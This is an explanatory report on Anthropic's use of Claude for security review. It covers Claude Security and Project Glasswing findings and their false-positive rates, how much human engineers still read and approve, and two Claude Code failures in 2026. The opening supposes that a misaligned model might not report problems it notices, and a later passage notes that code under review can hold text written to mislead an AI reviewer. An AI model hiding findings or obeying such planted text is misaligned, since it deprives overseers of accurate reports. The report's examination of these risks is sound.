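Anyone who relies on Claude's reviews must also trust it to report the problems it notices. A misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might not report them. In October 2026, METR judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low, but that the company's risk report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

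## How is Claude used to check the security of code?

A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone read, change or destroy things they should not be able to reach. Ordinary tests often miss vulnerabilities because the software still works for people who use it as intended. Krieger said that Claude responded to his pull requests by pointing out security vulnerabilities. He gave no example, but a missing permission check is a common kind.

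Suppose Claude writes this function for the server when it adds pinned conversations:

```
def pin(request, conversation_id):
    user = require_login(request)
    conversation = db.find(conversation_id)
    conversation.pinned = True
    db.save(conversation)
    return conversation.title, conversation.last_message
```

When a user pins conversation 4127, the browser sends that number to the server. The function checks that the user is logged in, finds the conversation, pins it, and returns its title and latest message. It never checks that the conversation belongs to that user. Anyone with an account can change the number to 4128 and receive another customer's latest message, and a short program could try every number in turn.

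The fix is to search for a conversation that has both that number and that owner. A test in which a user pins their own conversation would pass with or without the fix. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to start from something an attacker controls, in this case the number, and follow it through the code to see whether anything stops the attacker from using it to do harm. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* lists the same kind of flaw and gives the example of a request for order 123 that returns someone else's order.

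### How does this differ from older security tools?

Most companies use static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, usually by comparing it with known patterns. According to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), these tools catch common problems like exposed passwords and outdated encryption, but often miss broken access control and mistakes in business logic.

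A search for patterns of dangerous code would find no match in the pinning function, because the problem is a missing check. A general rule wouldn't include the fact that conversations have owners, but Claude could infer that from the rest of the program, for example by noticing that the functions for renaming and deleting conversations both check the owner.

Older tools are more consistent because they apply a fixed set of rules, whereas two Claude scans of the same code can report different flaws. Anthropic therefore tells users of its security plugin to keep running static analysis and checks of outside libraries. Teams can also combine the two approaches. After Claude finds one missing owner check, for example, a team could write a rule to find the same omission in every similar function.

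### Checking one change or scanning the whole codebase

A security check can cover one proposed change or all the code a company has already merged. Checking a change before it is merged is easier because there is less code to read and the author still remembers the work. Any flaws found then also haven't reached customers.

Checking only the changed code can miss flaws that already existed or that several changes create together. Suppose an old function returns any conversation by number, which is safe because only a page for support staff uses it. If a later change opens that page to customers, the diff won't include the function that makes this dangerous, but a scan of the whole codebase will cover both the function and the change. For a new Labs product, the two checks differ less at first, since a few pull requests of 2,500 lines may contain most of the program.

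Anthropic has released tools for both jobs.

| Tool | What Claude reads | How it checks a suspected flaw | What happens to the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security review command and GitHub action, August 2025 | The proposed change | A filter removes minor and doubtful findings | Claude recommends one |
| Claude Code Security, February 2026 | The whole codebase | Claude tries to prove or disprove each finding | Claude suggests a patch for a person to approve |
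| Claude Security, since April 2026 | Up to eight repositories, then new commits | Several stages of verification | An engineer opens the finding in Claude Code |
| Claude Security plugin | The codebase or one change | Separate agents verify each finding | A further agent reviews the patch |

Anthropic's oldest tools for checking code security with Claude date from 6 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic automates software security reviews with Claude Code* (2025). An engineer can type `/security-review` before committing code, or install a GitHub action that starts when someone opens a pull request. The action examines the changed files, gives each finding a severity rating and posts it as a comment on the relevant line. Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* says the two tools should complement, not replace, manual review and other security practices.

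The action deliberately leaves out some kinds of flaw. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer* lists several that the action's filter removes, including denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service so nobody can use it, and open redirects, which let an attacker disguise a link to a harmful site as a link to a trusted one. The filter reduces the number of trivial comments engineers have to read, but some of these flaws matter, and Claude Security does report open redirects.

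Claude Code Security extended the checks to whole codebases in February 2026, in a preview for a limited number of customers. On 30 April, Anthropic opened it to all Enterprise customers under the name Claude Security. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) describes scheduled scans in which Claude Opus 4.7 explains how to reproduce each flaw. SecurityWeek reports that the scans later moved to the more capable Claude Mythos 5.

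### How does a full scan work?

In the current version of Claude Security, Claude first reads the code and writes a threat model, a description of who might attack the system, what they can reach and which risks the company has accepted. Engineers can correct the threat model, and may need to, because the code doesn't always show how a company runs its software. For example, a service that looks open to the internet may be on a private network.

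The first scan takes from several minutes to hours. After that, Claude scans new commits at intervals that depend on how risky and complex the commits are. A finding reaches the engineers only after Claude has critically reviewed it. For the pinning function, Claude would look for an owner check elsewhere, perhaps in code that runs before every request.

Anthropic rates a flaw by how easily someone could exploit it in the program where it appears, so the same flaw can be serious in one program and minor in another. The examples below are hypothetical.

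| Severity | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Anyone on the network can read and change data, with no login or special conditions | Strangers can read and edit every conversation |
| High | Serious harm, but the attacker needs a login or a victim's action, or the damage is partial | Any customer can read other customers' messages |
| Medium | Limited harm, with one realistic condition such as a login | Any customer can see how many conversations another has pinned |
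| Low | Limited harm that also depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | The same number leaks, but only while the server restarts |

To fix a flaw, an engineer opens it in Claude Code, which writes a patch. After the patch is merged, Claude checks whether the flaw is gone, and reopens the finding if the flaw comes back.

The plugin checks its patches more formally. An agent that did not write the patch reads the diff and, if possible, runs the project's tests. It must vouch that the patch fixes the flaw, adds no new vulnerability and leaves the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged. If it can't, the engineer gets no patch, only a note explaining why. In the pinning function, a patch would fail the third condition if it stopped strangers but also stopped people from pinning conversations shared with them.

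### What has Claude found in Anthropic's own code?

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it used Claude to review its own code and had found it "extremely effective at securing Anthropic's systems". The announcement gives no examples or figures to support this. It says Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 vulnerabilities, but these were in other people's open-source software.

In June, Cherny said that security and maintainability had become bottlenecks at Anthropic after code review. Lichtenberg reported that the company uses Claude Security to scan for vulnerabilities on a rolling schedule. These scans supplement the security pass on each of the Claude Code team's pull requests.

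These accounts show that Anthropic uses the tools, but not how well they work there. The best-known catch in Anthropic's own code is a one-line change that would have broken authentication. That may not have been a vulnerability, since a broken login can lock customers out rather than let strangers in. A count of confirmed flaws would be more informative, especially if it separated flaws in code written by Claude from those in older code.

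Anthropic's products depend on open-source packages, so flaws in those packages affect the company too. In May, it committed to scanning every new package it adopts. A pull request that adds one line to import a package can bring in thousands of lines that no one at the company wrote.

### How often does AI-written code contain vulnerabilities?

ITPro cites two surveys by companies that sell security tools. Security staff named AI-written code among their top concerns in Black Duck's survey, and one in five chief information security officers told Aikido that such code had caused a serious incident.

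Neither result measures the rate of vulnerabilities in code. A company that merges eight times as much code may have more incidents even if each line is safer, and a security chief may not know whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty line. SiliconANGLE linked AI coding to a rise in security problems and cited Verizon's finding that 34% more attackers were breaking in through vulnerabilities, but those attackers could have been exploiting code written long before Claude existed.

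To measure the risk, researchers would need to give people and models the same tasks and look for vulnerabilities in both sets of programs. They would also need to check whether the programs worked, since a program can fail at its task and still have no vulnerabilities.

There is some reason to expect coding agents to make this kind of mistake. Many of the errors that agents overlooked in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment broke something the request had not mentioned, and people rarely mention security. For example, an engineer who asks for pinned conversations is unlikely to add that customers must not read one another's messages. But human reviewers aren't a strong alternative, since those in Bacchelli and Bird's study hardly ever commented on security.

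The growth in volume matters even if Claude's code is as secure as a person's. Suppose engineers used to introduce 100 vulnerabilities a year and their checks missed 20. With eight times as much code and the same number of vulnerabilities per line, there would be 800. To keep the number reaching users at 20, the checks could miss only 2.5% of them, compared with 20% before.

### What did Project Glasswing find?

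By far the largest set of published results comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities in important software before attackers could. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that most partners had found hundreds each.

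Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' results. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software don't appear in any public record.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, in a separate effort that the public can follow. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. Mythos Preview worked out how an attacker could use the flaw to forge certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. The attacker could then run a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

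Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of these results. The May figures in the table cover only flaws thought to be serious, while the November figures cover flaws of every severity, so the columns don't show a trend.

| | May 2026, high and critical only | 2 November 2026, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
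| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 75 (14% of those reported) | 629 (12% of those reported) |

The headline number of 37,966 is a count of suspicions, most of which no person has examined.

### How many of the findings are real?

Security firms hired by Anthropic did nearly all the checking, and they confirmed over 90% of the reported flaws they examined. They agreed with Claude's severity ratings less often. Of the 1,752 flaws that Claude had rated high or critical by May, the firms agreed that 1,094 were that serious, judged 493 to be real but less serious, and found that 165 were false positives.

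Even the 94.2% overstates how many findings are useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those in code an attacker can't normally reach. The firms also looked at the more serious findings first, so the rate may differ for the rest.

Results from curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, were much less favourable. curl's maintainers enrolled in Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects on request. On 5 November they received a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated one vulnerability medium and the other 44 low.

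Four days later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 of the reports that curl had made public. The maintainers had assessed 25 of them, confirming six (24%) as low-severity vulnerabilities and deciding that the other 19 were not vulnerabilities. They had nine left to assess.

The gap between 24% and 94% is partly due to different definitions. Curl doesn't count a real bug as a vulnerability if no attacker could use it. The firms were also checking mainly serious findings in hundreds of projects, while curl is one of the most thoroughly examined programs in the world and has few easy-to-find flaws left. Still, curl's figure is closer to what engineers would experience if Claude sent them every minor finding without a person checking first.

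Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has seen AI vulnerability reports improve. Early ones described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened, and curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in February 2026. By October, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, called the reports "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy. The slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describe AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding the security context, which fits the curl figures.

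GitHub and Microsoft also had to discard most of what AI found. In a pilot, the companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). The discarded findings were not necessarily false, since some may have been duplicates or too minor to report.

None of these figures measures recall, so they don't show how many vulnerabilities the scans missed.

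### Why does faster discovery move the work to fixing?

Claude can produce 45 reports in one email, but someone has to decide whether each is a vulnerability before anyone fixes it. This takes hours to days per report, according to Stenberg's slides, but fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. At four hours each, 45 reports would take one person 180 hours, or more than a month of full-time work.

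curl's maintainers could not keep up. Since 26 October they have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess them. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, all the key maintainers felt overloaded. The drawback is that attackers can read about a minor flaw before it is fixed.

Anthropic reported in May that other maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By November, the company had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without the independent check, in some cases at their request. Skipping the check removes Anthropic's bottleneck but leaves the maintainers to find the false positives.

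Critics have focused on how few flaws get fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), wrote in June that almost none had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". VulnCheck later compared 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 findings, a fix rate of 0.6%.

That comparison is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The dashboard shows 629 fixes out of 5,087 reports, or about 12%. VulnCheck's point about duplicates was better supported, since they rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals that month, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its own findings.

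Companies that own the code can patch vulnerabilities much faster than volunteers can. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic can likewise assign engineers to a flaw in its own products and release the fix without asking anyone else.

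Every patch is another pull request that needs tests, review and perhaps a person's approval. If scans confirm 100 flaws a week and a team can fix 40, the backlog grows by 60 a week, and a scanner that finds more makes it grow faster. Extra findings help only if the severity ratings are accurate enough for the team to fix the most dangerous flaws first. Checking each change before the merge also helps, because the author can fix a flaw in the same pull request.

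### What does a clean scan prove?

A scan that finds nothing makes a vulnerability less likely but doesn't rule one out. Suppose 20 of every 100 large changes contain a serious vulnerability, and the scanner finds 70% of them without raising false alarms. It flags 14 changes and passes 86, of which six are vulnerable. A clean result therefore lowers the risk from 20% to about 7%. If the scanner finds only 35%, the risk after a clean scan is still 14%.

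Running the scan again can help, because Claude may take a different route through the code. Contrast Security ran one scanner three times on the same code and reported that the scanner reproduced only 17% of its own findings. Three different scanners agreed on just 5% of findings. Contrast sells a competing approach, and findings that appear in only some scans may be false positives as well as real flaws, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a single scan.

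The scan's results also depend on the information people provide. If someone wrongly writes in the threat model that only employees can reach the pinning function, Claude may dismiss the missing owner check or rate it too low. Claude Security leaves findings that engineers dismiss out of later scans, so a hasty dismissal can permanently hide a real flaw. The code under review can also contain text written to mislead the reviewer.

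With the sample settings, the plugin's GitHub job doesn't scan draft pull requests until their authors mark them as ready. It also skips updates from Dependabot, a program that proposes newer versions of outside packages, and Anthropic tells customers to review those updates themselves. For large repositories, Anthropic recommends scanning one area at a time. The plugin's report lists which parts Claude examined and which it did not, so an engineer who sees no findings can check how much of the code that result covers.

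## What do the engineers still read and approve?

In March 2026, a person still had to approve every change to Claude Code. By July, people were reading only the more important changes and leaving others entirely to Claude.

Several people at Anthropic have described the arrangement. Boris Cherny described it in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026). Fiona Fung, who heads engineering for Claude Code and Cowork (a similar agent for office work), described it in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026). Cat Wu gave two accounts. O'Reilly reported the first, from a talk at its AI Codecon conference, scheduled for 26 March.

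| Date in 2026 | Who | Which code | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Cherny | Claude Code | Reviewed every change after Claude had, and approved it |
| 9 March | Anthropic | Any code checked by Code Review | Approved changes |
| 26 March | Wu | Claude Code | Skimmed most changes as reviewers, but had to understand every line as authors |
| 3 June | Fung | Claude Code and Cowork | Reviewed changes that needed expert knowledge |
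| 2 July | Krieger | Labs | Questioned Claude about a change instead of reading every line |
| July | Wu | Claude Code and other products | Read critical changes and left the "outer layers" to Claude |

In March, Cherny said a person had to stay involved "at least for now" because Claude Code's main customers are businesses that need security and privacy. He would skip human review only for something like a personal side project. Wu said reviewers assumed that the code worked and looked for obvious problems and violations of the team's design principles. Authors had to understand all of the code to prevent hidden vulnerabilities and respond quickly to incidents.

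By June, Fung wanted people to review changes only where their expertise mattered. Lawyers would judge legal risk, and specialists would check security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, where a program accepts data from a source that isn't fully trusted. Product managers and designers would judge whether a feature was good.

### Do these statements conflict?

Wu's rule is that authors must understand every line, but reviewers don't always read every line. Krieger said he doesn't when other people send him pull requests, and reviewers on Wu's team weren't doing so in March either.

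The weekend port is harder to reconcile with the rule, because Krieger was its author and can't have read all the code by Monday. Labs may never have had the rule, or Krieger may have studied the code later.

Even on the Claude Code team, some authors probably couldn't follow the rule literally. Cherny said in March that he shipped 20 to 30 pull requests a day, some of them thousands of lines long. If they averaged about 300 added and removed lines, as his did in December, reading 20 of them at 400 lines an hour would take 15 hours. Wu said the rule applied "for now". In October, InfoQ titled its article about the team "Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code".

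Cherny said in March that an engineer always reviews a change. Wu's July account conflicts with this, so the practice probably changed in between. Wu told Willison that the team had spent more than six months getting to the point where Claude could review some changes alone. That work began by about January, but people reviewed everything at first, so Cherny could still have been right.

Reviewing a change is also different from approving it. Anthropic said in March that approval was "still a human call". In July, Wu said that some changes no longer needed human review, but did not say whether a person still had to click the approve button. If someone clicked it without looking at the code, Anthropic's March statement would still be true, but the approval would not be a check on the code.

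### How does the team decide what people must read?

Important parts of Claude Code and the cores of Anthropic's other products have code owners. Wu said these owners review every critical change themselves.

Thariq Shihipar gave the example of the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model. One badly worded sentence there can affect every user, and tests may not reveal the problem. Wu admitted that the team isn't fully confident that it can measure whether a new wording is better. The team learns of some problems only when users complain, as they did when Claude Code told them it was time to go to sleep.

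Wu did not define the outer layers, but they presumably include code where a mistake would do little damage, such as menu text. The team stopped requiring human review for a set of files once it found that Code Review was "catching 100% of the issues there".

How convincing that is depends on the number of issues, which Wu did not give. At the usual 95% confidence level, Claude could still be missing almost 10% of such faults if it caught 30 out of 30, or 1% if it caught 300 out of 300.

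The evidence also gets weaker once people stop reading the files, because reviewers can no longer notice faults that Claude missed. The team then learns of a fault only if it causes trouble in use or someone happens to find it. Anthropic could keep checking by having people read a random sample of changes. If 2% of changes contained a fault that Claude had missed, a sample of 50 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one.

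Sorting changes by file can also miss a small edit in an outer layer that makes core code dangerous. For example, if an engineer opens a support page to customers, the owner of the core function behind it might never see the change. The risk classifier the team was using by October could catch this if it considers what the changed code can reach.

### Who is responsible for a change?

The Claude Code team makes authors responsible for their pull requests even after release. Without this rule, an engineer could spend 15 minutes asking Claude for 2,000 lines of code and leave a reviewer to spend five hours reading them. Wu said junior engineers would send out lots of pull requests and leave senior engineers "drowning in AI-generated stuff", unsure how well anyone had tested it. Authors who will have to fix the faults themselves have a reason to test the code first.

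The author is harder to identify when Claude starts the work. Wu once introduced a small bug and found that a colleague's Claude had already fixed it. The colleague had scheduled Claude Code to look for feedback that had gone unanswered for 24 hours and open a pull request for each problem. Under the ownership rule, that colleague would presumably be responsible for the fix, perhaps without having known about the bug.

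In his July talk with swyx, Krieger recalled seeing someone tell Claude that it was now responsible for part of the codebase and should watch a feedback channel and fix problems without waiting for instructions. But a manager can't hold Claude to account for an outage, so a named person still has to answer for that code.

Fung's team now cares less about who made a change, since Claude helps with all of them. Engineers who want to know what caused a fault or why the team made a decision now ask Claude first instead of finding the author. This is often quicker, but it gives authors less reason to remember how their code works.

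### How would Krieger review a 2,000-line change?

Krieger said in July that his teams were "definitely still bottlenecked on review", especially for changes to a program's architecture, meaning how its main parts fit together. More time would only partly help, because people struggle to understand what a large change does. A colleague who was sent 2,000 lines might reply, "it looks like code to me".

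Suppose a Labs engineer sends Krieger a 2,000-line pull request that adds pinned conversations. It comes with an artifact, in this case a page where Claude explains the change's purpose and trade-offs. Claude might explain that it stored the pins on the server so they appear on all of a user's devices, although this makes the list slightly slower to load.

Krieger then thinks of questions about the code and tells Claude to investigate them. He might ask what happens to a pin when its conversation is deleted, or whether any other feature depends on the order of the list. Claude searches the code and reports back, and Krieger decides whether the answers are good enough.

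He would pay most attention to the architecture, such as whether the pins get their own table in the database. Other features may later depend on that table, and moving customers' data after the release would be much harder than changing the design now. He would worry least about how the pin icon looks, since his team can fix cosmetic problems later.

Krieger said people still drive the review of really important changes, but he didn't say how he decides which changes are that important or how much of their code he reads.

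Shihipar told The Peterman Pod that he usually attaches an artifact to his pull requests listing every prompt he gave Claude, including those for approaches that failed. If Claude wrote the change from a single prompt, he tells his reviewers. He wants to avoid sending a 10,000-line pull request and having colleagues ask how much of it he has read. The prompts show what he asked for in his own words, so a reviewer can compare them with what Claude built.

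### Is a reviewer who relies on Claude checking independently?

The review is only partly independent of Claude. The reviewer chooses the questions, but Claude wrote the code and the explanation and also gives the answers, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. A person who reads only the explanation could be misled, as the AI reviewers in Yang and colleagues' tests were.

How much this matters depends on the fault. If Claude wrongly allowed five pins in each folder instead of five in total, it would probably mention the limit in its explanation. A reviewer who knew what the team wanted would notice the mistake there at once, probably faster than in the diff.

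An explanation helps much less if the code doesn't do what Claude thinks it does. Claude might write that pins survive a page reload, even though a bug deletes them. The reviewer would have to try the feature or see a test result to find out.

Omissions are even harder to spot. If Claude forgot to check that a conversation belongs to the user who is pinning it, the explanation probably wouldn't mention ownership. The reviewer would find the flaw only if they thought to ask whether one user can pin another's conversation.

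Reviewers can check more independently by asking for evidence they can judge themselves. Krieger could ask to see the line that checks the owner, or a test in which the server refuses a stranger's request, instead of accepting that the function is secure. He could also question Claude in a new session, since models judge their own work more favourably in the conversation where they produced it.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed often worried that overreliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They suggested helpful ways to deal with the other severe problems of AI review, such as inaccurate comments, but not with this one. Shihipar described a similar risk in learning from Claude. People may nod along to its explanation and think they have learned something without putting in the effort that learning takes.

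### How can a company make sure that a person approves?

Many companies want separation of duties, meaning that whoever makes a change can't also authorise it, so if Claude writes the code, a person should approve it. In its course for customers, Anthropic warns that requiring a set number of approvals on GitHub isn't enough, and recommends several more rules.

| Rule | What could happen without it |
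|---|---|
| Require a code owner's approval | GitHub counts a bot's approval towards the required number |
| Give every part of the code an owner, and make sure all owners are people | A change to a file without an owner needs no owner's approval |
| Cancel approvals when new commits arrive | Claude adds 300 lines after a person has approved the change |
| Turn off bypass | Someone with special permissions merges the change without approval |
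| Keep owners' passwords and access keys away from agents | Claude approves the change from an owner's account |

The last rule matters because an agent often runs on an engineer's own computer. If it can use a code owner's GitHub account, the record will show that a person approved the change when no one did.

These rules can ensure that a person approves a pull request, but not that the person reads it. Anthropic also suggests letting Claude answer comments and fix failed tests until only the owner's approval is missing. This saves work, but an owner who sees that every check has passed may be tempted to approve without much thought. The pull request's history records when each approval happened, so a company could look for ones that came too fast for a careful reading, such as ten seconds after a 2,000-line change appeared.

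Anthropic's advice may be stricter than its own practice. Anthropic tells customers to have a human owner for every part of the code, but Wu said that Claude alone reviews the outer layers of Anthropic's products. Its practice matches this advice only if a person still approves those changes without reviewing them.

### What did Anthropic's staff say about delegating to Claude?

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. On average, survey respondents used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work to it.

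Krieger's figure of "effectively 100%" six months later doesn't contradict this, since it can include code that a person still directed and checked. The models had also improved since the survey in August 2025, when the best models available were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Respondents may also have interpreted "fully delegate" differently, since a task that needs only a quick check might or might not count.

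Staff tended to delegate work that was boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and to keep high-level design for themselves. They were already supervising less closely, according to the company's records of Claude Code sessions. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2.

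Some employees worried that leaving too much of the coding to Claude was costing them the skills they needed to check its work. Anthropic called this the "paradox of supervision". One respondent worried less about being unable to code alone than about being unable to use AI safely. A security engineer said that one of Claude's solutions was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only someone with experience would have recognised it as a problem.

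Engineers also learn a lot by accident. One explained that someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code but gradually learns how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem. Colleagues may also teach one another less. One employee took 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer said that junior staff asked for help less often, though they learned faster.

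Others were less concerned. One admitted to losing skills but expected them to return if needed, and another doubted that programming would ever go back to the way it was. Some occasionally solved a problem without Claude to stay in practice.

The survey shows what employees thought, not how their skills changed. Their answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. To find out whether supervision is getting worse, Anthropic could give its engineers code with planted faults every year and see how many they find.

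### Do developers understand code that AI wrote for them?

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) ran a similar test with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot, without knowing they would be tested afterward. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces, and in a third that the participant had never seen.

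| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

A colleague reviewing a pull request is in much the same position as someone reading the unseen code. An author who let Claude write 2,000 lines may also be closer to that position than to the one in the middle row, because the participants worked on a single short function and had to fit the chatbot's answers into it themselves.

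For such small tasks, the loss of understanding was a modest drawback. AI cut the average writing time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, and participants then spent only 30 seconds longer looking for errors, although they found fewer. Some expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the task.

Code authors may not notice what they don't understand. Of the 33 participants who rated their understanding, 18 gave the same score to the code they had written alone and the code they had written with AI. Ten admitted checking the AI's code only superficially. But participants who gave themselves higher ratings found errors faster, so an author's self-rating is some evidence of understanding.

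*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits files directly, as Claude Code does. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some used the agent, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. They could review each edit as a diff and read the agent's summaries, much as Krieger reads Claude's explanations. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming built websites as good as more skilled students did, but understood their code less well. So a working pull request is poor evidence that its author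 could repair it.

Students will never maintain the code, so they may have less reason to study it than Anthropic's engineers do. The agent also used GPT-4.1, which is much older than the models available in 2026. A newer model might explain its work better, but it would also write more code for people to understand.

The way people use AI seems to matter as well. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, and the losses were mostly among people who delegated the work. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall effect in a study of 211 people, where access to an assistant improved later scores on unaided tests. Most of the gain went to those who asked it to explain concepts.

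People in both studies chose how to use the AI, so the more successful ones may simply have been more motivated. But the results suggest that Krieger will learn more about a change by questioning Claude than by reading its summary and approving.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for what builds up when teams accept working code before anyone can explain it or change it safely. Some teams in the study dealt with the debt by giving maintenance back to AI. One developer has AI analyse and fix each bug, then reruns the tests. This works until the AI can't find the fault, and then engineers have to learn the code during the outage, which Wu's rule for authors was supposed to prevent.

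## What faults got through, and how good is the merged code?

Anthropic has publicly explained two failures of Claude Code from spring 2026. On 31 March, it accidentally published the program's source code. During March and April, three changes made the program work worse for some users. Cherny had said on 4 March that an engineer reviewed every change to Claude Code, so people were probably still reading the code when these faults appeared.

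### How did the source code leak?

Users found that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code gave them access to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of its source code, according to The Hacker News (2026). Developers install Claude Code from npm, a public registry of software packages. Before each release, a build program turns the source code into a compact version that computers can run but people can hardly read. The program can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compact version back to the original lines, and version 2.1.88 included this file.

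Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. In ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*, Cherny blamed the process rather than any one person, and said the team had already improved the automation and would improve it further. In NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* (2026), the engineer Denis Stetskov quotes Cherny as recommending "more automation & claude checking the results" instead of more process.

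The leak is evidence against Anthropic's release process, not against large AI-written changes. The build program creates the source map after the merge, so a reviewer could read every line of a 3,000-line diff and never see it. At most, the diff might lack one setting that keeps the file out of the package. A short script could check each package and stop the release if it contains a source map. This check takes no judgement, so a script would be more dependable than asking Claude to look.

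Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the leak was the company's second of this kind in just over a year.

ITPro also counts two leaks, but within a week, because one of its two is a different mistake. Days before the other leak, Fortune (2026) found that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about its unreleased Mythos model. The reports don't connect that exposure to a code change of any size.

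### Why did Claude Code get worse?

In early March, users began reporting that Claude Code had become less capable. Nolan (2026) describes weeks of backlash in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. At first, Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, which affected different users at different times.

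| Change | In use | Effect | Why Anthropic released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less thinking by default | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | A bug got past reviews, tests and staff use |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Claude wrote worse code | The chosen tests showed no loss |

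Anthropic deliberately lowered the default thinking setting from high to medium and explained why in the program. Claude generally does better work when it thinks for longer, but Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, and the company reversed the change when users complained. The code did what the team wanted, so nobody could have found the problem by reading a diff, whatever its size.

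The deletion bug was a programming mistake. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy, or cache, of the text they have processed, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires after an hour without activity, and the servers must then process the conversation again. Anthropic wanted to delete the old reasoning once at that point, to leave less text to process.

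Claude Code deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose an engineer comes back from lunch and asks Claude to continue reorganising some code. Claude decides to keep an old function because the export tool needs it. A few turns later that reasoning is gone, and Claude might remove the function. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing their cached copies, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

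This bug got past several reviews by people and by Claude, two kinds of automated tests, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, and an experiment running only inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

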